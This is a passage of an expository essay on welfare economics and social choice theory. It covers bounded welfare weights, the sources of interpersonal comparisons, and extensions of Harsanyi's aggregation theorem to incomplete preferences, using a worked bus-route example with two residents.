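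The new scale also depends on which options are on the list. At a bound of 1.3, the express is better than the old route, because its gain of 1 exceeds 1.3 times 0.75. If the town drops the ordinary move, Karl's worst option, the express becomes his worst and his loss from it grows from 0.75 to 1. The express and the old route are then unranked, even though neither has changed.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, are open about this problem. They describe a "preparation stage" at which an observer chooses comparable welfare numbers, and they accept that other people need not agree with the choice. Their example is how quickly extra income loses its value, on which they think fully rational observers can disagree completely. Welfare weights cover only part of such a disagreement. If one official measures welfare by income and another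 by its logarithm, a rise from 10 to 20 is half as large as a rise from 20 to 40 for the first official, and equally large for the second. No weight for the person can turn one scale into the other.

### A new unit or a real change

Karl's numbers might double because the analyst started using smaller points or because Karl really has twice as much at stake. Invariance at every step treats both cases alike, even though the ranking should stay the same in the first and may well change in the second. If Karl's stake in the old route really grew eightfold, the officials would have good reason to switch from the express to the old route, as in the table.

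As Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Sen noticed in 1977 that the standard framework cannot distinguish a real change in everyone's welfare from a change in the unit of measurement. In their example, two people have welfares of 40 and 70 under x, and 50 and 50 under y. A rule chooses the option with the larger sum unless somebody falls below a threshold of 30, in which case it chooses the option that is better for the worse-off person. The rule chooses x, with a total of 110 against 100. If everyone's welfare really falls by half, to 20 and 35 under x and 25 and 25 under y, the rule chooses y. If the analyst then halves the unit, the original numbers return, and a rule that uses only the numbers must choose x again, although the people are still just as badly off as they were after the fall.

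Morreau and Weymark solve this by making the scale part of the rule's input. A scale consists of the available values, their order and an interpretation of what they mean, much as a marking guide explains what work deserves an A. The rule can then respond to a real change in welfare without responding to a change of unit. This fits well with keeping a set of welfare weights together with its reference scale.

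Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that the marking guide helps much with well-being, since it is unclear what the guide would contain. He removes numbers from the foundations. How good an option is for Karl is not itself a number, just as his height is not, and Nebel's rules take these degrees of goodness directly as input. The input has no units, so a change of unit doesn't affect it.

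Nebel also repeats the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning against inferring an assumption about comparability from an invariance condition. A utilitarian may believe that we can compare how well off Ines and Karl are, and still think that only their gains and losses matter. Her ranking would ignore levels for moral reasons, so its invariance would be no evidence that levels are incomparable. The warning also applies to partial comparability, since the fact that bounded scale factors cannot form an invariance class doesn't show that rough comparisons are incoherent. Nebel grants that satisfying the usual invariance conditions counts in a theory's favour, other things being equal, but he thinks we can reasonably reject those conditions.

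### Varying the weights, or the scales themselves

In Sen's model, a weight given to a person stays the same whichever options we compare. Blackorby proposed in 1975 that a person's importance should vary with the social states under comparison. The more strongly someone feels about a pair of states, relative to some norm, the more say that person would have over how the pair is ranked. Blackorby's procedure gives a nested sequence of partial orderings that reflects these strengths of feeling.

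Some restrictions are necessary here, because the usual proof of transitivity adds up comparisons made with the same weights. Suppose instead that a rule for three people weights each gain or loss by its own size, so that 3 points count as 9 and 2 points count as 4. One change gives the first person 3 points and takes 2 from each of the others. This counts as an improvement, because the weighted gain is 9 and the weighted losses total 8. Two more changes do the same for the second and third person. Each counts as an improvement, but after all three everybody has gained 3 points and lost 4. Blackorby's assumptions have to exclude sequences like this one, since his rankings are orderings. His norm also needs its own justification, because somebody must decide what counts as a strong feeling for each person.

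Ben Fine, who had responded to Sen's paper with a note in 1975, later loosened the individual scales as well. His *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference for the utility sum* (1996) starts from the sum of utilities and restricts the range of numbers that each person may receive. As the range narrows, the sum ranks more pairs of options. We can describe the restrictions by a degree of comparability, which concerns trade-offs between people, or by a degree of ordinality, which concerns how strongly each person prefers one option to another. At the ordinal extreme, we know only the order of each person's options, not the distances between them.

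The minibus illustrates this second kind of uncertainty. Suppose the officials are certain that Ines's gain from the ordinary move equals Karl's loss, at 4 points each, but know only that the minibus would give each of them between a quarter and three quarters of the full change. If the minibus replaces the old route, Ines gains between 1 and 3 points and Karl loses between 1 and 3. The two options are therefore unranked, even though the officials are certain of the weights. They would also be unranked if both differences were exactly 2 and Karl's weight could be anything from a third of Ines's to three times hers.

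Fine shows that one kind of restriction can replace the other. Giving more weight to worse-off people corresponds to giving less value to satisfying the higher levels of each person's preferences, so that moving someone from a terrible option to a tolerable one adds more than moving someone from a good option to the best. He compares this to measuring income inequality, where aversion to inequality is equivalent to giving the poor extra weight. But the two kinds of uncertainty can affect the same pair of options differently. In the minibus example, uncertainty about the middle option leaves the old route and the ordinary move equally good, while uncertainty about Karl's weight would leave them unranked. An analyst should therefore find out which kind of uncertainty people have before treating all of it as uncertainty about the weights.

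Fine (1985), in *A note on the measurement of inequality and interpersonal comparability*, constructs measures of inequality and welfare that add up a separate term for each person. Their ranking stays the same when all incomes rise in proportion, but they need not treat people symmetrically. Under these conditions, the terms can differ between people only by a constant multiplier, which acts as a welfare weight. Fine regards this as the simplest form of interpersonal comparability.

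### Where the comparisons come from

None of these methods produces a comparison between Ines and Karl from information about each of them separately. Bezembinder and van Acker made this point in their 1987 critique of Sen's model, which Pivato lists among the responses to the model. They compare social choice with one person's choice between options that differ in several respects. If a traveller keeps choosing between faster and cheaper tickets, we can work out from her choices how much money she would give up to save an hour, so the comparison between time and money is a result of the measurement.

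The analogy with society fails at this step because there is no prior set of social choices from which we could work out how many of Karl's points equal one of Ines's. We also cannot use a social ranking calculated from their weighted welfares as evidence for the weights. Bezembinder and van Acker conclude that Sen's partial comparability belongs entirely to what they call factual measurement, in which the welfare quantities must exist before the choice.

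Sen can accept most of this. His model was meant to show what follows from rough comparisons, and it can do that without supplying them. D'Aspremont and Gevers concede the same point for the whole framework with their preparation stage. Pivato also notes that work on aggregation takes a system of approximate comparisons as given, and he offers a separate model of where such a system might come from. But the critique counts against anyone who treats a weight set as a neutral technical device. An official who lets Karl's weight range from half to twice Ines's has made a claim about the two of them, and needs either evidence about their lives or a moral argument to support it.

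## Setting the range of weights

To find defensible limits for Karl's weight, an official can compare facts about people's lives, measure how small a change each person notices, ask people to agree on exchange rates in pairs, or collect weights from a panel and use their spread. If she combines these methods, she should record which one she used for each limit, because they are prone to different errors.

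### Comparing people's lives

Pivato models rough factual comparisons. Each person has a psychological state, which includes personality, beliefs, desires and memories, and a physical state, which includes health, wealth and location. The model ranks combinations of these states by how good they are for whoever is in them. Ines's psychology with good health and no bus might rank above Karl's psychology with a bad knee and no bus. Pivato intends the ranking to record facts, not anyone's opinion, and he expects it to leave some pairs unranked. Two combinations are easy to rank if the physical states are very different or the psychologies are very similar.

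He imposes two conditions. First, if two combinations share a psychology, they must be ranked as a person with that psychology would rank their physical states. Second, however well or badly off Ines is, some physical state, possibly an extreme one, must leave Karl at least as well off as she is, and another must leave him no better off than she is.

Pivato argues that people can make such comparisons because they already compare their present selves with their past and future ones. A woman may correctly remember that she enjoyed the piano less as a teenager than she does now. Her teenage self had other tastes, beliefs and abilities, so she is comparing two different psychologies, which is what Pivato takes an interpersonal comparison to be. Similarly, people save because they believe that an older self will get more from the money than their present self would. Anyone deciding whether to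 train for a profession, start psychotherapy or take an addictive drug is choosing between future selves who will want different things, and cannot choose well without comparing them. If people routinely compare different psychologies within their own lives, Pivato thinks it plausible that they can also compare some outside their own lives.

The last step is the weakest, because Ines remembers being a teenager but has never been Karl. The arguments are strong against the claim that comparing different minds is meaningless, but they are much weaker evidence that an official can compare these two neighbours.

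Pivato, building on work by Ortuño-Ortin and Roemer, extends the comparisons by letting people judge only psychologies similar to their own and then linking these judgements in a chain. The chain can produce a contradiction even if neighbours never disagree. Suppose four psychological types form a circle, and each type is better off than the one before it even with one point less. Then the second type at 8 is better off than the first at 9, the third at 7 is better off than the second at 8, and the fourth at 6 is better off than the third at 7. The first type follows the fourth in the circle, so it would be better off at 5 than at 9. Pivato proves that chaining works if, roughly, the space of psychologies has no hole for a chain to loop around and the local judgements fit into fuller rankings that agree where they overlap.

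This model compares how well off people are, whereas welfare weights apply to gains and losses. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, therefore compares changes directly. On one reading, "Ines would gain more from a bus than Karl would" means that an even chance of being Ines with a bus or Karl without one is preferable to an even chance of being Ines without a bus or Karl with one. Pivato adds up everyone's gains under each utility function that fits the available comparisons and ranks one change above another only when all the sums agree, much as Sen's method does with weights.

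The 2010 paper gives an example of how to set numerical limits, in which the largest possible ratio between two people's scales grows with the psychological distance between them. If the ratio is at most 2 for people one unit apart, it is at most 2³ = 8 for people three units apart. The range would then be much narrower for twins than for strangers, which seems right. But Pivato gives this only as an illustration, and an official would still have to decide how to measure the distance and how fast the limit should grow.

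### Counting noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Under Weber's law, proposed in 1834, this difference is proportional to the starting amount, so someone who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change in a 100-gram weight needs 20 extra grams to notice one in a 1-kilogram weight.

Such thresholds affect preferences too. In an example by Luce, a coffee drinker cannot tell a cup with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two grains from three. If indifference were transitive, she would have to be indifferent to the amount of sugar in her coffee. A more realistic assumption is that she prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than some threshold. Each person's threshold is then a natural unit for that person's utility.

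Edgeworth proposed in 1881 to treat the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure as equal for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend this proposal in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. It makes each person's weight the inverse of their threshold, the smallest increase they can notice. If Ines's threshold is 0.4 points on the reference scale and Karl's is 0.2, a gain of 4 points is 10 noticeable steps for her and 20 for him, so his weight is twice hers.

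They derive the proposal from a condition they call Consistency. Society has its own threshold, and when only one person's situation changes, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. Suppose Ines's utility rises by exactly her threshold. She does not prefer the change, so society doesn't either, and social value rises by at most the social threshold. She prefers any larger rise, so it must raise social value by more than the social threshold. If social value doesn't jump as her utility rises, then a rise of exactly her threshold adds exactly the social threshold. The same holds for Karl, so a rise of one threshold for either of them adds the same amount to social value.

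Consistency involves a comparison between Ines and Karl, even though it applies only when one person's situation changes, because society's threshold is the same whoever is affected. Someone who doubts that Edgeworth's steps are equal has just as much reason to doubt Consistency.

The proposal fits some common judgements. If a department has one parking space by the door, most people would give it to a colleague who uses a wheelchair instead of one who walks easily. Two steps on the way to the office would be a noticeable burden only for the first colleague. But Argenziano and Gilboa describe a case that goes badly. Two people share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur perceives many more steps in quality between them than a layperson does, so she gets the better bottle. The rule thus rewards her for a palate she probably developed by drinking good wine, while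 the layperson never gets the chance to learn. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that their model covers a single period, and that a model with changing thresholds, which they leave to future research, might give the layperson the better bottle.

Even without the unfairness, it is doubtful that someone who notices more steps between two wines gains more from the better one. Thresholds may also be open to manipulation. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that pretending to be insensitive only lowers a person's weight, and that nobody can pass a test by detecting differences they cannot perceive. This is a good answer for laboratory tests, but it is less convincing when the colleague who walks easily insists that two steps are a terrible burden to him. In that case, Argenziano and Gilboa rely on society not to believe him.

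Thresholds need not give an exact weight, because the 75% is only a convention. Suppose that at 90% Ines's threshold is 0.6 and Karl's is 0.5. His weight is then 1.2 times hers instead of twice hers, and the official could use the range from 1.2 to 2. For every weight in that range, leaving the bus route alone is better than moving it, since Ines gains 4 and Karl's weighted loss is at least 4.8.

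Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that data on consumer choices can supply the common unit. Market outcomes also imply weights, but very different ones. In their earlier paper, they show that a competitive market also maximises a weighted sum of utilities. If people follow Weber's law and are equally sensitive to, say, the amount they save for their children, each person's weight in that sum is proportional to their savings, so someone with ten times Ines's savings would have ten times her weight. Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one dollar one vote". An official who took her limits from market outcomes would be accepting the existing distribution of wealth as the measure of how much each person's welfare counts.

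### Agreeing on exchange rates in pairs

Another approach is to ask people directly how their gains and losses compare. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, show that few answers are enough. They assign preferences to groups as well as individuals, and allow group preferences to be incomplete. Under their main condition, the extended Pareto rule, if two groups with no members in common both prefer x to y, so does the group that combines them.

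Suppose A and B agree that a point for A counts twice as much as a point for B, and B and C agree that a point for B counts twice as much as a point for C. When C is indifferent, the rule requires the group of three to follow the pair A and B, so A's weight is still twice B's in the larger group. Similarly, when A is indifferent, the group must follow the pair B and C, so B's weight is still twice C's. A's weight is therefore four times C's, even though nobody compared A with C.

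If A and C agreed on a rate of 3 instead, the three rates would allow a kind of arbitrage, as inconsistent currency rates do. Giving A 1 point and taking 1.9 from B would count as an improvement. So would giving B 1.9 and taking 3.7 from C, and then giving C 3.7 and taking 1.2 from A. After these three improvements, B and C are back where they started and A has lost 0.2. The no-arbitrage condition rules this out.

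For n people, n − 1 pairwise agreements are enough, provided that they connect everybody. Twenty people form 190 pairs but need only 19 agreements. The result also requires the utility functions of any three people to be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the other two.

Baucells and Sarin (2002) explain in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* how a pair could reach an agreement. In one example, two people assign utilities to sums of money, with 0 for nothing and 1 for $1,000. A utility of 0.50 for $500 means the person values $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000 equally.

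| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The pair | 0 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 1 |

The two compromise on a utility of 0.55 for $500. This is 0.8 times the first person's figure plus 0.2 times the second's, so a point for the second person counts a quarter as much as a point for the first. The pair's figure for $200 must then be 0.24. If they chose 0.32 instead, the pair would sometimes prefer a gamble that neither person prefers. For example, both would rather have a 60% chance of $500 than a 75% chance of $200 with a further 12% chance of $1,000, but the pair's utility would be 0.33 for the first gamble and 0.36 for the second.

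This method obtains the comparison from the people themselves, but it records a compromise, and the more stubborn negotiator may end up with the larger weight. Baucells and Sarin recommend that pairs compromise on more outcomes than they need to, look at the ranking their agreement implies, and revise the agreement if one of them has unknowingly given up too much. They leave open whether it matters who negotiates with whom, but it could matter a great deal, because a mistake in one agreement affects every weight further along the chain.

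The extended Pareto rule is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose a society weights people by rank, giving worse-off people more weight. The weights are 2 and 1 in a group of two, and 3, 2 and 1 in a group of three. A change that moves two people from 4 points each to 3 and 6.1 raises their weighted total from 12 to 12.1. If we add a third person who has 4 points throughout, the total falls from 24 to 23.1. The pair prefers the change and the third person is indifferent, but the group of three rejects it. Anyone who wants weights to depend on rank must therefore give up the rule, and with it the fixed weights that Sen's method uses.

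Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, extend the result from pairs of people to larger groups. If two groups share a member and each can rank every pair of options, the combined group can too. The same holds for any number of groups linked through shared members. This requires that, for each person, there are two options between which only that person has a preference. Without this condition, different weights can produce the same preferences for the whole group. In their counterexample, a group of two and a group of three share one member and each has a complete ranking, but the four people together do not.

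### Ranges that have to fit together

Baucells and Shapley's result requires exact rates for the chosen pairs. If people can agree only on ranges, the ranges must still be consistent with each other, and checking this can narrow them. Suppose the judgements are those in the second column, where A/B means A's weight divided by B's.

| Ratio | Stated range | Consistent range |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 |
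| B/C | 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 |
| A/C | 3 to 5 | 3 to 4 |

A/C is the product of A/B and B/C, so the first two judgements put it between 1 and 4. Only values from 3 to 4 also fit the direct judgement. This narrows the other two ranges. Since A/C is at least 3 and B/C is at most 2, A/B must be at least 1.5. By the same reasoning, B/C must also be at least 1.5.

The narrower ranges can help rank a change that doesn't affect one of the three people. Suppose a change gives A 1 point, takes 1.4 from B and leaves C unaffected. Under the stated range for A/B, the change is unranked. Under the consistent range, which is narrower because of the comparison between A and C, A's gain is worth at least 1.5 of B's points, so the change is an improvement.

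Even the third column allows too many combinations of weights if we read its rows separately. A/B and B/C cannot both be 1.5, because A/C would then be only 2.25. A linear programme that includes all three stated ranges finds the consistent limits. It also detects contradictions. For example, if A/C had to be at least 5, no weights would satisfy all the conditions, and somebody would have to revise a judgement.

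Ranges widen along a chain of comparisons unless direct comparisons narrow them. If five people form a line and each person's weight is within a factor of 2 of the next person's, the weights at the two ends can differ by a factor of 16. If the other four are each compared with the same person instead, no two weights can differ by more than a factor of 4. Choosing a central person whose circumstances everyone understands can therefore help, as can adding direct comparisons for the pairs most likely to be in conflict.

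### One dissenting evaluator

The official could also ask a panel for weights and allow every weight between the lowest and the highest. In Pivato's version, each member of a jury ranks all the combinations of psychology and circumstances, and the jury ranks two combinations only when its members are unanimous. The jurors don't need to share a theory of well-being, and no juror's disagreement is ignored. But this method can give a single juror a great deal of power.

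Suppose ten evaluators each state A's weight relative to B's. Nine give figures between 0.8 and 1.25, and the tenth says 5. A change would give B 3 units and take 2 from A. The nine value A's loss at no more than 2.5 of B's units, so they all approve. The tenth values it at 10 and disapproves, so the change is unranked. Any figure above 1.5 from the tenth would also leave it unranked. Adding evaluators can widen the range but never narrow it, so larger panels tend to leave more pairs unranked even if opinion in the population is no more divided.

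One remedy is to drop the highest and lowest figures. The remaining eight all lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so the change counts as an improvement. The official could instead keep all ten figures and accept any verdict that nine evaluators support. When the comparison involves only two people's weights, the two methods always give the same result.

With three or more people they can differ, and Pivato warns that a supermajority rule can produce cycles. Suppose x gives A, B and C 2, 0 and 1 points, y gives them 1, 2 and 0, and z gives them 0, 1 and 2. Of three evaluators, one gives A a weight of 4 and the others 1, the second does the same for B, and the third for C. Two of the three then rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. A nine-out-of-ten rule is safer because it rules out cycles of fewer than ten steps. At most one evaluator in ten disagrees with each step, so at least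 one would have to agree with all of them, and that evaluator's own ranking would be a cycle, which is impossible.

Trimming the weights before ranking the options avoids cycles, because the result is still an intersection ranking. But trimming each ratio separately can produce contradictions. Suppose three evaluators give A/B as 1, 2 and 2, and B/C as 2, 1 and 2, so their figures for A/C are 2, 2 and 4. Dropping the highest and lowest figure for each ratio leaves A/B, B/C and A/C all at 2, but the first two imply that A/C is 4. The official can avoid this by dropping an evaluator's whole set of weights, or can repeat the consistency check after trimming.

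None of this shows that the tenth evaluator is wrong. She may have misread the scale, or she may be the only one who knows that A would have to give up a medicine. The official should ask for her reasons before dropping her figure, and should choose the trimming rule before knowing which options it favours. The official can also report that the change is an improvement for any weight up to 1.5, and that nine of the ten evaluators gave weights below that.

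### Who sets the limits

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, reviews the ways of estimating how much an extra dollar is worth to different people. He concludes that each relies on strong assumptions and that somebody has to choose the weights by judgement. He adds that, at a given income, weights are likely to be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left to live. An official who thinks that old people's claims should count fully will refuse on moral grounds to use these smaller weights, even though they may be reasonable estimates of benefit.

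The people affected know most about what they stand to gain or lose, but they also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate. If Ines and Karl can each add any weights they like to the set, only the Pareto ranking is left. They can supply evidence without making the final decision on the limits. Experts can assess that evidence, but they have no special authority to decide how much priority a poorer or older person should have. There is a good case for leaving that decision to an elected body, or to a panel that the public has reason to accept. Whoever decides should separate uncertainty about the size of a loss from disagreement about how much it ought to count, since research can narrow only the uncertainty.

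Setting a range of weights is itself a value judgement. If an official lets Karl's weight vary from half to twice Ines's, she rules out counting his points three times as much as hers. Critics may object that the range hides this judgement, and it does if she presents it as neutral. But the range rules out less than a single weight would, and if she publishes it with her reasons, others can see what she has excluded.

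A wider range is also not necessarily more neutral. The express bus ranks above the old route at a ratio bound of 2.5, but the two are unranked at 3. If the town keeps the old route whenever the options are unranked, an opponent of the express can block it by getting the bound raised to 3. He can present this as caution and does not have to argue that the old route is better.

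## Aggregating people whose own preferences are incomplete

So far, Ines and Karl have each had a single list of welfare numbers, and the only doubt has been how to weigh hers against his. But Ines may be unable to say whether she would rather have the express, which would get her to work sooner but would be crowded, or the minibus. An official who gives each option one number on her behalf settles a question that she left open. Most of the work on this problem extends a theorem that John Harsanyi proved for people whose preferences have no gaps.

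### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. He assumed that every person follows expected utility theory: a person's utility function gives each outcome a number, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. He assumed the same about society's ranking. He linked people's preferences to society's ranking only through a Pareto condition, which requires that if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, society ranks p at least as high as q.

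These premises imply that society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones,

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where none of the weights θᵢ is negative and γ is a constant that does not affect the ranking. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, also state a version with a weaker premise, called Pareto indifference, which requires only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. The result is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative.

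A coin toss shows why other formulas fail. Suppose heads gives Ines 8 and Karl 2, tails gives Ines 2 and Karl 8, and another plan gives each of them 4.5 for certain. Both expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A society that scored each outcome by its worst-off person would give the toss an average of 2 and the other plan 4.5, so it would choose the plan that both people like less. A weighted sum never leads to this choice, because adding over people and then averaging over outcomes gives the same result as averaging first and then adding.

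The theorem does not fix the weights. Any non-negative weights satisfy the premises, even zero for everyone but one person. As in Sen's model, the weights have meaning only relative to a reference scale. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, point out that Harsanyi introduced interpersonal comparisons only after stating the theorem. He combined them with a condition that treats people alike to get from a weighted sum to an unweighted one.

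The theorem also does not show that society is adding up well-being. Ines's utility function describes how she ranks lotteries, but it may not measure how well off she is. The rest of this section assumes that utilities represent both preferences and well-being.

### Several utility functions for one person

A single utility function ranks every pair of lotteries, so it cannot represent incomplete preferences. A set of functions can, as Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells showed in 1998 and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004. Ines finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in her set. If p's is higher under one function and q's is higher under another, she cannot compare the two lotteries.

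When the list of outcomes is finite, a preference has such a multi-utility representation if and only if it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness. It must be reflexive and transitive, and it must satisfy independence, which means that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare. It must also be continuous, so that if p is at least as good as each lottery in a sequence, it is at least as good as the lottery they converge to. The representation is like Sen's intersection ranking, applied to one person's set of utility functions.

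Danan and colleagues give two reasons for using such sets. Ines may be undecided, or she may have complete preferences that the official only partly knows, and the same mathematics applies in both cases.

In the table below, Ines does not know how much crowding would bother her, and Karl does not know whether he would find the walk to the express stop tiring or pleasant. Each person's set consists of two functions and all their averages.

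| Option | Ines, crowding no bother | Ines, crowding a bother | Karl, walk tiring | Karl, walk pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old route | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Minibus | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Express | 12 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Neither Ines nor Karl can compare the express with the minibus. Ines definitely prefers the express to the old route, while Karl prefers the old route, since the express is at best as good for him.

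The reference scale now has to cover each of a person's functions. If we multiplied all the numbers in Ines's second column by 10, her preferences would stay the same, but her doubts about crowding would have a much larger effect on any sum.

### One function from each person

Danan and colleagues' main result extends Harsanyi's theorem to this setting. Society's preference may also be incomplete, so it is represented by its own set of utility functions. Under the Pareto condition, every function in society's set must be a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights.

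Suppose Ines's weight is 1 and Karl's weight, k, ranges from 1/2 to 2. Taking one function from each table column gives four combinations, and the entries below show how the weighted sum changes with k.

| Combination | Express against minibus | Express against old route |
|---|---|---|
| No bother, tiring | +4 to +5.5 | +2 to +6.5 |
| No bother, pleasant | +7 to +10 | +8 |
| Bother, tiring | −3 to −1.5 | −5 to −0.5 |
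| Bother, pleasant | 0 to +3 | +1 |

If the town uses all four combinations, the express is unranked against both other options. But the theorem does not require the town to use all four, and if it leaves out the third, the express is better than both other options.

The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem. Suppose the town used a function u₀ that is not a weighted sum of this kind. We can treat each function as a point with one coordinate for each outcome. The permitted weighted sums, with any constants added, form a convex cone, and u₀ lies outside it. The theorem then gives a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and u₀ strictly on the other. The surface's coefficients add up to zero because the cone contains every constant, so they describe a shift of probability between outcomes that turns some lottery q into another lottery p. Every function of every person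 gives p at least as high an average as q, but u₀ gives p a lower one. Everyone therefore finds p at least as good as q but society does not, which violates the Pareto condition.

The argument works only if the cone includes its boundary. Otherwise, u₀ may be a limit of such sums without being one itself. This problem cannot arise if each person's set is built from finitely many functions, as it is for Ines and Karl.

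Under Pareto indifference alone, each person can contribute two functions, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. For example, the town could take Ines's first function, add twice Karl's "pleasant" function and subtract his "tiring" one. The express then scores 12 + 14 − 4 = 22. Suppose a bench at the stop would raise Karl's "tiring" number from 4 to 5 and change nothing else. The express would then score 21, although the bench makes nobody worse off. Pareto indifference allows this because it applies only when everyone is indifferent, and people with gaps in their preferences are rarely exactly indifferent between two different lotteries. To avoid penalising improvements, the town needs the full Pareto condition.

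If individuals' preferences are complete and only society's are incomplete, society's set reduces to a convex set of weightings, which must all agree for society to rank one option above another. This is Sen's ranking, except that the theorem permits weights of zero. So anyone who accepts the expected utility axioms for individuals, the same axioms without completeness for society, and the Pareto condition is committed to some set of weights. The theorem does not determine how wide that set should be.

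In the opposite case, everyone's preferences are incomplete but society's ranking is complete. The town then uses one weighting and one function for each person. It might decide that crowding does not bother Ines.

The town can also tie the weights to the functions. It could count Karl's points double if he finds the walk tiring and half if he finds it pleasant. Danan and colleagues show that we cannot always describe society's set by one list of weights and a separate list of functions if the numbers in each function are fixed. Here, we could get the same result by doubling Karl's "tiring" column, halving his "pleasant" column and using equal weights. This would not generally work if his weight also depended on whether crowding bothers Ines. If the town publishes only its range of weights, it may therefore leave out part of what determines its ranking.

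### Respecting doubts that people share

When the town leaves out the third combination, it ranks the express above the minibus, although neither Ines nor Karl finds the express at least as good as the minibus. The Pareto condition does not prevent this, because it applies only when everyone finds one option at least as good as the other, and here nobody does.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition called Pareto\* for incomplete preferences. If nobody finds x at least as good as y, society must not find x at least as good as y. Each person may strictly prefer y or be unable to compare the two.

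Their theorem runs in the opposite direction to the 2015 result. Under Pareto\*, for every combination of individual functions, society's set must contain a weighted sum of that combination, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. The theorem assumes that there is some pair of outcomes that every function of every person ranks strictly and in the same order. The old route and no bus are such a pair.

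One direction of the proof is short. If nobody finds x at least as good as y, each person has a function that ranks y higher. Society has a function that is a weighted sum of these, which must also rank y higher, so society cannot find x at least as good. For the other direction, Kurata and Nakamura suppose that society's set contains no weighted sum of some combination of individual functions. A separation argument then produces two lotteries such that every function in that combination ranks one higher, while every function in society's set ranks the other at least as high, which violates Pareto\*.

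The third combination gives the express 1 point less than the minibus for both Ines and Karl, so it favours the minibus under any weights. Once the town includes this combination, the express cannot rank above the minibus. Ines definitely prefers the express to the old route, however, so Pareto\* does not apply directly to that pair. Pareto\* requires the town to give the third combination at least one weighting, but the town may choose one that favours Ines.

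| Condition | What it requires | What it implies about functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society | Every social function comes from some combination |
| Pareto\* | If nobody finds x at least as good as y, neither does society | Every combination produces some social function |
| Non-Reversal | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, society does not find y at least as good | At least one social function comes from at least one combination |

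Pareto\* fixes a defect in the rules from 2015. In Harsanyi's original setting, if everyone has the same utility function, society must have it too. The 2015 rules do not guarantee the natural extension, that if everyone has the same set of functions, society has that set too. Suppose everyone in a town has Ines's two functions and so, like her, is undecided between the express and the minibus. The 2015 rules allow the town to keep only the function on which crowding does not matter, and so to rank the express above the minibus. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto\* any function that everyone shares must also be in society's set, up to a change of scale. If everyone shares the whole set, the two Pareto conditions together imply that society's set is the same.

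This is persuasive when the shared doubt is about values, because the town seems to have no grounds for being more certain than all of its members. It is less persuasive when people are uncertain about how a change will affect them. Suppose each of 1,000 residents thinks they might gain 10 points or lose 1 from a new timetable, depending on how their habits develop. None of them can compare it with the old timetable, so under Pareto\* the town cannot judge the new one at least as good. The obstacle is the possibility that all 1,000 residents lose. If their habits develop independently and gains and losses are about equally likely, this will almost never happen, and the residents as a group can expect to gain a great deal. An official who has these probabilities should use them to calculate each person's expected gain before applying the condition, instead of treating the two possibilities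 as two utility functions.

### One rule for every possible set of preferences

The theorems so far concern one group of people with fixed preferences. They don't specify how the weights should change if Ines's preferences change, which a town needs to know if it wants a standing rule. In 1994, Philippe Mongin studied the case where everyone has a single utility function and the rule must work for all possible functions. He showed that if the rule also considers only two options at a time, as Arrow required, the Pareto and expected utility conditions lead to a weighted sum with the same weights every time.

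Danan (2021), in *Partial utilitarianism*, proved that this result does not survive gaps in people's preferences. If each person may have a set of functions, no rule can satisfy all of the following:

- If every function of every person gives two options the same number, society is indifferent between them.
- The ranking of two options depends only on the numbers that people's functions give to those two.
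- Society's ranking is complete.
- Society's ranking satisfies independence.
- Society is not indifferent between all options in every case.

Danan (2022) sketches the two-part proof in slides also titled *Partial Utilitarianism*. All the conditions except completeness and the last one imply that only the range of each person's differences matters, and that narrowing the ranges can never remove an "at least as good as" judgement. When the express is compared with the old route, Ines's range is +1 to +8 and Karl's is −3 to 0.

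If we widen Ines's range so that it runs from −8 to +8, and Karl's so that it runs from −3 to +3, swapping the two options leaves both ranges unchanged. The express must therefore be at least as good as the old route exactly when the old route is at least as good as the express. Since the ranking is complete, the two must be equally good. Narrowing the ranges to their original size cannot remove the judgement that each option is at least as good as the other, so they are still equally good. The same argument applies to every pair of options and every set of preferences, so the rule can never rank one option above another.

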